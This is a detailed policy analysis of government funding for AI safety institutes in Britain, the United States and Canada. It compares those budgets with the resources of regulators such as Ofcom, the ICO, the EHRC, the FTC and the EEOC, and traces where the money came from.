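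Stephenson described a lack of resources as a significant problem, but the other two regulators at the hearing were much less worried about money. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom called the pace of change a challenge, but one "that we are resourced to meet". He mentioned around 100 technology experts as well as Ofcom's 60 or so AI specialists. William Malcolm of the ICO said it could "always use more to do more" but worked within the budget it had.

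Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* is therefore a little misleading as a summary of the hearing. The headline reflects Stephenson's view, and the article attributes it to her further down, but the opening paragraphs give the impression that all three regulators were asking for more money. The difference matters because a general increase for regulators would send a lot of money to bodies that have not complained very loudly. (Officials who depend on the government's goodwill may of course be reluctant to complain in public.)

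### How much regulators spend on AI

Total budgets are much too broad for this comparison, since Ofcom also deals with late post and radio interference. The ideal figure would be each regulator's spending on AI. While the consultation on the 2023 white paper was still under way, an MP or peer asked DSIT what share of each regulator's budget went on AI, how many staff worked on it full-time or part-time, and whether there were plans to increase either.

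The minister's answer, on Parallel Parliament, contains no figures. DSIT sponsored four relevant regulators at the time, including the ICO and Ofcom. The minister said their work on AI was difficult to separate out because it was part of their wider work.

This excuse is partly reasonable. When the ICO investigates a recruitment company that collects personal data without permission and also uses AI to rank candidates, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the case is about AI. But plenty of organisations estimate how their staff divide their time, and even a rough estimate would be more useful than none. Without one, critics can treat the £10 million as everything regulators spend on AI, and ministers can cite regulators' total budgets as if all that money were available for it.

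Staff numbers are the best substitute for comparable budget figures. In early 2024, a survey by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found about 230 data scientists and AI specialists at the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom, the ICO and the MHRA combined. That is more than twice AISI's technical staff, so much of the government's AI expertise is outside AISI.

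The count of 230 is generous, because many of these people were not regulating AI. Excluding the Bank's 82 data scientists, who may have had little time for AI, leaves about 148. Some of the others probably spent their time using machine learning to analyse their regulator's own data. But the count also leaves out lawyers and caseworkers who handle complaints about AI but do not specialise in it.

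Ofcom's technical staff does not appear to have grown much. Ofcom told the Lords committee that it had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts, and Breeze gave about the same number two years later, though the two descriptions may not cover quite the same jobs. AISI started well behind Ofcom but grew from no staff to more than 100 technical staff in about three years.

### Money to regulate AI and money to use it

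Announcements about "AI funding for regulators" can refer to money for regulating AI or money for using it. For example, a regulator might address a harm from AI by investigating a company whose software turns down disabled job applicants. It might also buy software that helps its staff read documents faster, but the time saved may or may not go to AI cases.

The £10 million from February 2024 was mostly for regulating AI. Ministers announced it as a single sum, and it is unclear how they later divided it or how long regulators had to spend it. The £2 million the government gave the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2023 was probably also mostly for regulating AI.

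In 2025 the government offered another £2.7 million. According to Startups Magazine's *UK offers regulators £2.7M to trial AI and streamline business approvals*, it went to projects at bodies such as Ofgem (the energy regulator), the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The projects included using AI to analyse accident reports, a single platform for regulatory guidance, and pilots in nuclear waste management. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted faster approvals and said this did not mean lower safety standards.

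Nearly all of this is money for regulators to use AI. It may well be good value, and a nuclear inspector who has tried AI tools is probably better at judging a power station's plan to install them. But it does very little for somebody wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. Adding it to the £10 million would overstate the money for regulating AI by about a quarter.

The Regulators' Pioneer Fund is harder to classify. DSIT's Regulatory Innovation Office awarded £8.9 million through it in 2025-26 for "more effective, pro-innovation regulation". The office's four priority areas were space, drones and autonomous technology, engineering biology, and AI in healthcare, so probably only part of the money concerns AI. The office describes its work as cutting red tape, which can include making rules clearer but is not the kind of enforcement that critics have in mind.

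The four sums add up to £23.6 million, which the government provided to help regulators with AI and innovation. Only about £12 million of it is clearly for regulating AI.

### Working out the ratios

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sums | £100 million ÷ £10 million | 10 to 1 |
| Average share of the £10 million | £10 million ÷ 13 regulators | £0.77 million each |
| AISI and the EHRC, 2025-26 | £66 million ÷ £17.1 million | 3.9 to 1 |
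| AISI and three regulators' total budgets, 2026-27 | £60 million ÷ £369 million | 0.16 to 1 |

Some corrections leave the headline ratio of ten to one largely unchanged. If regulators spent their £10 million over the same two years as AISI's £100 million, they would spend £5 million a year to AISI's £50 million, which is still ten to one. If they spent it all in one year, the ratio would be five to one in that year and far higher in the other. Including the £2 million for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum lowers the overall ratio to about eight to one.

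A bigger problem is that one figure is a whole budget and the other is an addition to existing budgets. The ratio is decent evidence that ministers put far more into starting their own testing body than into preparing regulators for AI, but it doesn't show that regulators had a tenth of AISI's resources.

Comparing cumulative totals also makes the ratio grow every year, even if the government's priorities don't change, because AISI gets an annual budget while the regulators' £10 million was a single sum. By the end of 2025-26, AISI's cumulative funding had reached £166 million, nearly 17 times the regulators' £10 million. By 2029-30 it will be £406 million without the October increase, or about 41 times as much.

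The £0.77 million figure is £10 million divided by 13, because Computer Weekly counted at least 13 British regulators with AI-related remits. MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used 14 and got about £0.71 million, so the choice of count makes little difference.

An equal share of £0.77 million is 4.5% of the EHRC's annual budget, 0.6% of the ICO's fee income and 0.3% of Ofcom's income. This average shows that the fund could not have paid for a substantial team at every regulator, but not what each one received. Dividing AISI's £100 million by it gives a misleading ratio of 130 to one, because that compares one institute's total with a thirteenth of the regulators' fund.

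Comparing AISI's £66 million with the EHRC's £17.1 million is fairer in some ways, because both figures are whole budgets for a single year, funded from general taxation. The government planned to spend 3.9 times as much on testing advanced AI as on all of its equality regulator's work, from disability access to human rights.

Part of the ratio, though, is due to the freeze in the EHRC's grant rather than to anything about AI. If the grant had risen to £26.3 million, the ratio would have been 2.5 to one. The EHRC is also unusually poorly funded for a regulator, which makes it an unusually favourable example for critics. AISI had roughly half the income of the ICO, which handles many of the complaints people have about AI.

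AISI's budget also includes some work on present harms, so comparing it with the EHRC's does not simply set money for distant risks against money for present harms. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee about the institute's new name, Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. Fraud and child sexual abuse already happen, and Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority deal with them too. AISI's budget does not, however, include work on discrimination, which is the EHRC's main business.

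AISI's budget is, however, much smaller than regulators' combined total budgets. Its £60 million for 2026-27 is about 16% of the combined income of Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC. Even with another £40 million a year from the October increase, it would be about 27%, and including more regulators would lower both figures.

The larger combined income of Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC is a weak answer to the complaint that regulators do too little about AI. To match AISI's £60 million, they would have to spend about a sixth of that income on AI. That seems unlikely, since Ofcom's 60 AI experts would cost about £6 million a year at £100,000 each including overheads, or less than 3% of its income. Regulators' fees also come with obligations, so the ICO must keep handling complaints about lost medical records even though AI has become more important.

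The same £100,000 per person gives a very rough estimate for comparing AI spending on both sides. The 230 specialists in the Lords survey would cost about £23 million a year, which makes AISI's £66 million nearly three times as large. Excluding the Bank of England's data scientists lowers the regulators' total to about £15 million and raises the ratio to about 4.5 to one. If each remaining specialist works with one lawyer or caseworker who costs the same, the ratio falls to a little over two to one.

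The estimate depends heavily on how many of these specialists work on regulating AI. If only a third of the 148 outside the Bank do, and nobody else is counted, the regulators' spending would be about £5 million and the ratio would be 13 to one. Ten to one could therefore be about right for spending on AI, but only by coincidence. A ratio between two and five to one seems more likely for 2025-26, and the gap would widen once AISI starts to receive the extra £120 million.

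## Was the UK institute paid for with new money or at the expense of existing work?

The UK institute was probably paid for partly with new money and partly at the expense of existing work, although published budgets account for less than half of the first £100 million. At least £20 million came from other departments, and there is no sign that the Treasury added money specifically for the taskforce. No regulator clearly lost funding to it. If the institute displaced anything, it was mostly an earlier plan to spend the same £100 million on building and adopting AI.

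### Where the £100 million came from

When ministers announced the £100 million in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they called it "initial start-up funding" and said it came on top of about £900 million for computing. They did not explain whether the Treasury had raised DSIT's total budget to pay for it or DSIT had found the money within its existing budget.

The supplementary estimates are more helpful. The government uses these each February to ask Parliament to approve changes to the current year's budgets, including quite small ones. In HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2023-24* (2024), there are seven transfers to DSIT for the "Foundation Model Taskforce", which had by then become the AI Safety Institute:

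| Contributor | Amount | Type of money |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Work and Pensions | £6 million | Capital |
| HM Revenue and Customs | £4 million | Capital |
| Security and intelligence agencies | £3.75 million | Capital |
| Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | £2 million | Capital |
| Department for Transport | £2 million | Day-to-day |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | £2 million | Day-to-day |
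| Department for Culture, Media and Sport | £0.5 million | Day-to-day |

The transfers add up to £20.25 million. This was new money for DSIT, whose total budget rose, but not for the government as a whole, because the contributors gave up the same amount. The loss probably had little effect on them. The Department for Transport's £2 million was about 0.01% of its day-to-day budget. The culture department received slightly more than it gave, because DSIT paid it £562,000 that year for supporting the AI summit.

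The two largest contributors run the benefits and tax systems. Their contributions fit the taskforce's original purpose, which included buying AI for public services, better than its later work on frontier risks. These departments may have expected useful pilots in return for their £10 million, in which case they ended up paying for safety research instead. The estimates don't include reasons for the transfers.

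Departments kept contributing in 2024-25, when DSIT (2024) told Parliament in its budget memorandum that capital contributions to the institute from several departments had increased by £6.5 million. If this came on top of the £15.75 million in capital that they gave the year before, they gave £22.25 million in the second year and £42.5 million altogether. If £6.5 million was the whole of the second year's contribution, the total was £26.75 million. DSIT described the transfers as support for the Prime Minister's April 2023 announcement, so they most likely counted towards the £100 million. Other departments would then have paid for between a quarter and two-fifths of it.

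The rest seems more likely to have come from DSIT's own budget than from the Treasury. A department that needs extra money during the year can claim on the Reserve, the Treasury's contingency fund. DSIT made 15 such claims in 2023-24, including £49,000 for AI skills and £536,000 for the ICO, but none for the taskforce.

The supplementary estimates don't settle whether the money was new, because they cover only changes made after the main budget of May 2023, and the Treasury could have added the money just before then. However, when DSIT described how its funding had changed since the 2021 spending review, it mentioned the transfers from other departments but no addition from the Treasury for the taskforce.

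DSIT has listed additional Treasury funding for other programmes, such as £40.5 million in 2025-26 for AI Exemplars, which tests AI in public services (DSIT, 2026). If the Treasury had provided most of the taskforce's £100 million, there would probably be a similar entry for it.

If DSIT found the money itself, the most likely source is its broadband budget. Building Digital UK, the part of DSIT that pays for better broadband and mobile coverage, gave up £182.6 million of capital to other parts of the department in 2023-24, three-quarters of all the capital DSIT moved between budget headings that year. The heading that included the taskforce gained £37.9 million. DSIT attributed another £50.3 million of that heading's growth the following year mainly to reallocations between it and broadband.

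However, the same heading also covers telecoms and cyber security, so these figures do not show how much of the money, if any, went to the taskforce. DSIT said it had "surrendered and re-prioritised" £148.1 million from Project Gigabit, its main broadband programme, but did not list the programmes that benefited.

Even if the taskforce's money came from broadband, the broadband budget may not have lost anything it could have spent in 2023-24. DSIT gave up £156.6 million of capital it could not spend that year, which is more than the taskforce's whole two-year budget. It also postponed £10 million of the taskforce's own money to a later year. A delayed broadband project would have left money unspent whether or not ministers had set up an AI institute.

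AISI's £60 million a year from 2026-27 is part of the research budget that DSIT received in the 2025 spending review. DSIT expected that budget to grow faster than inflation up to 2029-30 while AISI's allocation stayed flat in cash terms, so AISI's share would fall from just under 0.5% to about 0.4%. It is hard to argue that AISI was taking money from other research under those plans, although the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 will raise its share.

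### Regulators' budgets over the same period

The EHRC has the strongest complaint about funding, but its grant was frozen 11 years before the taskforce began, so the taskforce cannot have caused the freeze. At most, the taskforce used money that could have ended it.

Even the opportunity cost is a little speculative. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how official thinking about AI from 2016 to 2022 concentrated on bias, transparency and other immediate concerns. Discrimination by algorithms was therefore near the top of the government's AI agenda for about six years, with no safety institute to pay for, yet the EHRC's grant stayed frozen. The EHRC seems unlikely to have received the £100 million if ministers had not set up the taskforce.

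Other regulators were also short of resources before 2023. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, found in 2022 that a lack of AI expertise, poor coordination and limited resources would make the government's plans for regulators difficult to carry out.

One figure does look like evidence that ministers took money from the ICO to pay for AI testing. According to DSIT, the administration budget it provided for the ICO fell 58%, from £14.4 million in 2023-24 to £6.0 million in 2024-25, the institute's second year.

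But the table compares the ICO's final budget for one year with its opening budget for the next. In 2023-24, the heading that covers the ICO and Ofcom started with an administration budget of £17.05 million and finished with £26.1 million, after a claim of £9.1 million on the Reserve. The equivalent lines for the start of 2024-25 add up to £17.1 million, almost the same as the previous year's opening budget. DSIT also said further claims were due later in the year. So the apparent cut is probably a matter of timing, and the ICO gets most of its income from fees anyway.

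The record of Reserve claims points slightly the other way. In 2023-24, the Treasury gave about £9.6 million from the Reserve to the heading that covers the ICO and Ofcom, including the £536,000 of capital for the ICO, and gave none to the taskforce.

The ICO's capital budget has also fallen, from £2.9 million in 2025-26, according to DSIT, to £0.5 million at the start of 2026-27. AISI's planned budget fell by £6 million between the same two years, so AISI is unlikely to have benefited from the cut.

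There may have been indirect losses in the departments that contributed to the taskforce. The Department for Work and Pensions gave the most, £6 million, and is the parent department of the Health and Safety Executive, one of the regulators that ministers expected to deal with AI. The estimates for the taskforce do not show which of the department's programmes the money came from, but because it was capital, it is unlikely to have come from inspectors' salaries.

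None of this rules out a small loss at some other regulator. A modest cut to AI work could easily go unnoticed without separate figures for AI spending.

### Could ministers have moved the money?

The Treasury's restriction on turning capital, such as AISI's research money, into day-to-day spending mattered a lot in the taskforce's first year. DSIT gave up £156.6 million of unused capital that year while claiming about £93 million of extra day-to-day money from the Reserve, some of it for accounting costs such as depreciation. A department in that position could fund a research institute fairly easily but would struggle to pay for more caseworkers.

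The Treasury was evidently willing to make exceptions to this barrier. In the same year, according to HM Treasury, DSIT switched £32.6 million from capital to day-to-day spending, under the heading for its own running costs. Less than a third of that would have covered the roughly £9.2 million a year that the EHRC has lost to inflation since 2012. Ministers could have asked for a similar exception for regulators.

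The £4.5 million that the taskforce received from the transport, foreign and culture departments was day-to-day money, so it could have paid for about 56 specialists at regulators for a year at £80,000 each. The trade-off with regulators is most direct for this money, but it made up less than a twentieth of the taskforce's £100 million.

Regulators can also use capital for some purposes. The Regulators' Pioneer Fund, for example, is in DSIT's capital budget. If the ICO developed a better method for auditing recruitment software, the work would probably count as research under the Treasury's rules, but investigating a company that uses such software would not. Ministers could therefore have spent much more of the research budget on regulators' technical skills without asking for an exception, although that would have done little for enforcement.

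Departmental boundaries were not much of an obstacle either. DSIT puts AI, the ICO and Ofcom under the same budget heading. The EHRC's grant came from a different department in 2023, but ministers could have transferred money to that department for the EHRC, just as they moved £6 million from the Department for Work and Pensions to the taskforce.

AISI's money also had no special protection against this. DSIT needed the Treasury's permission to take money from its ring-fenced budgets. In 2024-25 these covered depreciation and certain loans and investments but not the institute, although DSIT was discussing new ring fences with the Treasury at the time.

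It would have been simpler to let Ofcom and the ICO raise and spend more in fees, but this would not have helped the EHRC, which has no fee-payers.

The accounting rules were much less of an obstacle at the 2025 spending review, when ministers set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30. They could have planned then for a smaller research budget and larger grants to regulators. DSIT's research budget was £58.5 billion over four years, so they could also have found the money for the EHRC without cutting AISI's £240 million.

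### Staff and the older AI bodies

The government already had two AI bodies when it set up the taskforce. It founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to help ensure that organisations used AI responsibly. In 2021, the CDEI published a plan for developing an industry of private firms that check AI systems. The Office for AI, a policy unit, helped write the 2021 national AI strategy and the March 2023 white paper. Both bodies worked on subjects closer to present harms than AISI does, so one might suspect that the institute replaced them.

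There is little evidence on whether the taskforce took money or staff from the Office for AI or the CDEI. The Office for AI was a joint publisher of the white paper, but DSIT published the government's response to the consultation in February 2024 under its name alone, which suggests that the Office for AI had lost its separate identity by then. Neither body appears in DSIT's list of budget changes for 2023-24 or in its memorandum for the following year, so those documents do not show what either body cost or where its money and staff went.

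A small policy unit can also lose influence without losing money if ministers stop asking for its advice. That would still be displacement, but it would not show up in a budget.

The taskforce does not seem to have relied on the CDEI or the Office for AI for its researchers. In answer to a parliamentary question, a minister said DSIT had 14 AI researchers, as part of what was then the Frontier AI Taskforce (Parallel Parliament), and did not mention any at the other two bodies. The taskforce was building a research team, while the older bodies mostly wrote policy and guidance, so they were probably not competing for the same people.

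There is little sign that AISI drew many staff away from regulators either. Ofcom's team of AI specialists stayed about the same size while AISI expanded. The team might have grown if AISI had not been hiring, but large technology companies were competing for the same specialists and could generally pay more than Ofcom or AISI.

There is a stronger case that the institute diverted attention from existing work. In 2023, the central functions for coordinating regulators made slow progress while ministers were busy with the taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit. Senior officials quite plausibly had less time for regulators as a result.

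### The plan to build and adopt AI

The taskforce began mainly as industrial policy, so people who wanted the government to build a British language model or buy AI for hospitals can more reasonably say they lost the £100 million than regulators can. The taskforce was also supposed to help direct the £900 million for computing towards foundation models.

By June, the taskforce's first priority was safety research, though its £100 million in funding had not changed. In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth welcomed the Prime Minister's plans for AI safety, a field he said had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

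During the intervening eight weeks, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and all three signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Ritchie and colleagues describe the taskforce as a growth policy that Sunak's government then turned towards safety. Nothing in their account suggests that ministers were choosing between the taskforce and regulators when they changed the purpose of a programme that already had money attached.

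It is unclear how much the original plan lost through the change, because safety was part of the taskforce's job from the beginning and the published budgets do not divide its spending by purpose. The government has since funded much of the original plan through AI Exemplars and the Sovereign AI Unit. The industrial policy was therefore delayed more than abandoned, and by 2025 it had considerably more money than AISI.

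The case that the institute displaced the computing programme is weaker. The £900 million was for a very powerful "exascale" supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to researchers. Both were capital projects, so they could have competed with the institute for money. In 2024-25, for instance, DSIT supported the part of the AI Research Resource at the University of Bristol from its existing budget.

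Cutting back a supercomputer project would not be evidence that AISI had taken money from regulators. The savings would be capital, which DSIT could not freely spend on caseworkers. They could also be many times larger than AISI's budget, so funding AISI would be an unlikely reason for the cut. By 2026-27, DSIT was increasing its spending on the AI Research Resource while AISI's planned budget fell.

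### The narrowing of AISI's remit in 2025

When AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias. In October 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had previously led the CDEI's work on regulation, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that references to algorithmic bias had been "explicitly dropped from its stated agenda".

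Birtwistle presented the change as part of a general turn towards deregulation. His other examples included the government's target of cutting the cost of regulation to business by 25% and the appointment of a former Amazon executive to chair the Competition and Markets Authority. He also said that regulators were not well resourced to deal with AI. If he is right about the turn towards deregulation, regulators' problems have more to do with ministers' views of regulation than with the cost of AISI, and closing AISI would not solve them.

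AISI's new remit reduced official interest in biased algorithms, a present harm, but it took no work or money from a regulator. The EHRC still had to enforce the Equality Act, and its grant stayed at £17.1 million in the following financial year. AISI kept a budget of £66 million that year despite having fewer subjects to cover. Ministers could have given the EHRC a few million pounds to study biased algorithms when AISI stopped covering them, but there is no sign that they considered it.

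AISI may not have done much on bias before 2025 either. In November 2023 ministers included bias among the risks that the institute would test for, but they also gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That mission doesn't obviously cover biased recruitment software, a problem that people had known about for years. DSIT's research plans show AISI's budget as a single line, so they don't show how much it spent on bias or what it did with the money afterwards.

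## How do the budgets compare in the United States and Canada?

The American institute has had a regular budget of about $10 million a year since 2024, while each of the main federal regulators that deal with harms from AI had more than forty times as much. The institute took money from other scientists' work in its own agency, not from regulators. Canada's 2024 budget promised a safety institute nearly ten times as much as a planned AI regulator, which never opened. That is almost the same ratio as in Britain, but when both sums are annual, the institute's funding is only about twice the regulator's.

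### The American institute's budget since 2024

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, early in fiscal 2024, which had begun that October. In March 2024, Congress allowed the institute "up to $10 million", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding To Establish A U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which calls the money a down payment. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, could have spent less than that.

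A second $10 million came in July 2024 as a one-time award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology (GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024)). Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, welcomed the award but said that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations" (FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*). She and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, had asked for another $10 million in the regular budget, but Congress had refused.

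The Biden administration wanted much more for fiscal 2025. The Office of Management and Budget proposed $65 million for the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI". NIST itself requested an extra $47.7 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) divides that request among research, testing infrastructure, technical guidance and help for organisations that wanted to measure AI risks. Both sums covered other work as well as the institute.

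Congress provided neither. It never passed an ordinary budget for fiscal 2025. Instead, a law of 15 March 2025 extended the previous year's funding terms until the end of September, as the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) noted in a letter to House appropriators. The institute presumably kept its $10 million ceiling.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This changed its purpose more than its budget. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: adoption of AI in the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None is mainly about discrimination, privacy or consumer fraud, but only the last two are close to what people usually mean by AI safety. CAISI's budget is therefore no longer a very good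 measure of American spending on AI safety.

For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $831.9 million for all of NIST, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Congress rejected the cut. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement that accompanied the final spending law set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million for CAISI. NIST puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million.

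The administration now wants to increase CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. (*NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 slide presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives $28 million, probably because of rounding.) About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million is for research and published evaluations. NIST would add 34 posts and expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four.

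| Fiscal year | Request | What the institute received |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million more, from two members of Congress | Up to $10 million, plus $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for all of NIST's AI work | Probably up to $10 million |
| 2026 | A large cut to NIST as a whole | Up to $10 million ($11 million by NIST's count) |
| 2027 | $27 million | Undecided in early December 2026 |

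In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. An authorisation only permits spending. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law each year, so even if it had authorised $100 million, it could have provided only $10 million.

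The appropriations for fiscal 2027 are late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and the temporary law keeping agencies open expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally hold spending at the previous year's rate, so CAISI is probably still running on about $11 million a year. That is roughly £8 million, compared with the £60 million the British institute was due to receive for 2026-27.

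### Three federal regulators

The United States has no general data protection regulator like Britain's ICO. Three agencies cover much of the same ground as the British regulators:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.
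- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the law against discrimination at work. In 2023 it obtained $365,000 for job applicants from a tutoring company whose software had automatically rejected older people.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises lenders. It told them that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when an algorithm made the decision.

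All three were far larger than the institute in its first year:

| Regulator | Funding for fiscal 2024 | Multiple of the institute's $10 million | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | $425.7 million | 43 | Congress, partly offset by fees such as those on company mergers |
| EEOC | $455 million | 46 | Congress |
| CFPB | Up to about $785 million | 79 | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank |

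These are total budgets, and most of the money has nothing to do with AI. The FTC also reviews mergers, for example, and the CFPB handles complaints about mortgages. But the three agencies would have matched the institute's $10 million by spending only 0.6% of their combined $1.67 billion on AI. The three British regulators would have had to spend about a sixth of their combined budget on AI to match the British institute, which is much less plausible.

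The British complaint that the government gave far more to a testing institute than to regulators therefore probably does not apply to the United States in 2024, even if only AI spending is counted. Including the extra $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund would raise the threshold to only 1.2%.

How Congress divides its spending also helps show whether the institute could have taken money from these regulators. NIST and the EEOC get their money from the same annual bill, which covers commerce, justice and science, so they compete for money under one spending cap. The FTC gets its money from a different bill. The CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, so cutting it gives appropriators no extra money to spend on NIST.

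The EEOC, which is thus the regulator most likely to have lost money to the institute, received $455 million from Congress in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, the year the institute started. That was a small cut after inflation, but the institute's $10 million equals only 2.2% of the EEOC's budget, and NIST had to fund the institute from its own research budget. The FTC's funding fell from $430 million to $425.7 million, in a bill that did not fund the institute.

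### Cuts to the regulators from 2025

The regulators' position became much worse after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the CFPB suffered most. In February its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 staff, but a federal judge halted the dismissals the next day. In July, Congress cut the CFPB's maximum funding by almost half, from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's past operating expenses.

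For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed smaller cuts to the FTC and the EEOC. It requested $383.6 million for the FTC, 10% less than before, and about $435 million for the EEOC, 4% less. Each would still have had about forty times CAISI's budget.

The EEOC's budget in particular is a poor guide to what happened there. Trump dismissed two of its commissioners in January 2025, which left it without the quorum it needed for some major decisions until October. The agency also removed guidance on AI from its website. In April, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages a group without proof of intent. Many complaints about biased hiring software are of this kind, because employers rarely intend their software to reject women or disabled people. Under this policy, the EEOC could do very little about these complaints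 even with its full $455 million budget.

CAISI does not appear to have displaced funding for these regulators. Its budget stayed at about $10 million while the administration tried to shrink all three, and the fall in the CFPB's maximum funding alone was more than thirty times CAISI's budget. The administration also proposed deep cuts to NIST. General hostility to these regulators explains the pattern much better than a preference for testing frontier models.

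### Did the institute take money from the rest of NIST?

In its first year, the US AI safety institute's $10 million came from NIST's existing budget. Szakal, who presented the budget to NIST's outside advisers, described this as "reprogramming" the agency's base funding, which means moving money from one activity to another within the same account. Congress had told NIST it could start an institute but had not given it more money to do so.

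NIST's budget was shrinking at the time. FedScoop put the cut to its total budget at nearly 12%, although Szakal's figures show a 10% fall, from $1,627 million in fiscal 2023 to $1,460 million in 2024. Both percentages overstate the cut to NIST's own work, because more than half of the fall was in "community projects", money that Congress sends through NIST to named outside recipients such as universities. Without those projects, NIST's budget fell 6%, from about $1,233 million to $1,157 million.

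NIST's laboratory funding fell from $890.5 million to $857.2 million. After the institute received its $10 million, the other laboratory programmes had about $847 million, $43 million less than the year before. The institute therefore accounts for a little under a quarter of their loss. This is the clearest case of displacement at any of the institutes discussed so far, though the $10 million was only 1.2% of laboratory funding.

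NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress in May 2024 that the cuts had led to a hiring freeze and that NIST had let go of students and postdoctoral researchers working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical measurements and biology (Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024)). She blamed the budget as a whole, not the institute, and asked for more money for the institute in the same hearing. But $10 million would have paid for around 30 posts, since NIST's laboratory budget works out at about $320,000 per post, including equipment and other costs.

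It is less clear whether NIST's other AI work lost funding that year. Szakal listed 16 areas that would keep their 2023 funding, including quantum science, cybersecurity and privacy, and forensic science. The list did not include AI, except for any AI work covered by "standards for critical and emerging technologies". NIST's existing AI researchers, who had written its voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks, including bias, may therefore have been among those who lost funding to the institute.

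The later figures are more detailed, and AI does well in them:

| NIST laboratory funding ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including CAISI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| Communications, cybersecurity and privacy | 135.2 | 135.2 | 128.1 |
| Core measurement science and services | 388.8 | 332.0 | 284.7 |
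| All laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |

NIST's traditional work in core measurement, such as calibrating instruments and maintaining the units that industry relies on, lost $57 million in fiscal 2026. Quantum science gained $28 million, biotechnology $16 million, and AI only $5 million, so the shift away from measurement benefited quantum research far more than AI. CAISI's budget hardly changed.

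NIST's total budget rose from $1,157 million to $1,847 million in the same year. Almost all of the increase was $663 million for community projects, which returned after a year without any funding. They received about sixty times as much as CAISI, while laboratory funding fell by $13 million. Congress could have used a small part of that money to fund a much larger institute or to restore most of what the laboratories had lost since 2023.

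The 2027 request is a better test of displacement because the administration proposes to more than double CAISI's budget and cut almost everything else. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes the overall federal proposal as a shift from cybersecurity and standards towards AI and quantum research. At NIST, however, funding for quantum research would fall by nearly a third, to its 2025 level.

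The proposed cuts to NIST's laboratory programmes total about $145 million after allowing for inflation. About 11% of that, $16 million, would stay in the laboratories as new AI funding for CAISI. If the administration dropped its plans for CAISI and returned the money to the other programmes, they would still lose about $129 million, because most of the cuts would shrink NIST rather than fund CAISI.

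This plan would keep funding for NIST's other AI work about level, at $45 million in 2026 and $46 million in 2027, after subtracting CAISI's $11 million and $27 million from the AI totals. The House had not accepted the whole plan by June 2026. Its version gave the laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration wanted, but kept $175 million for a small-manufacturer assistance programme that the administration wanted to abolish.

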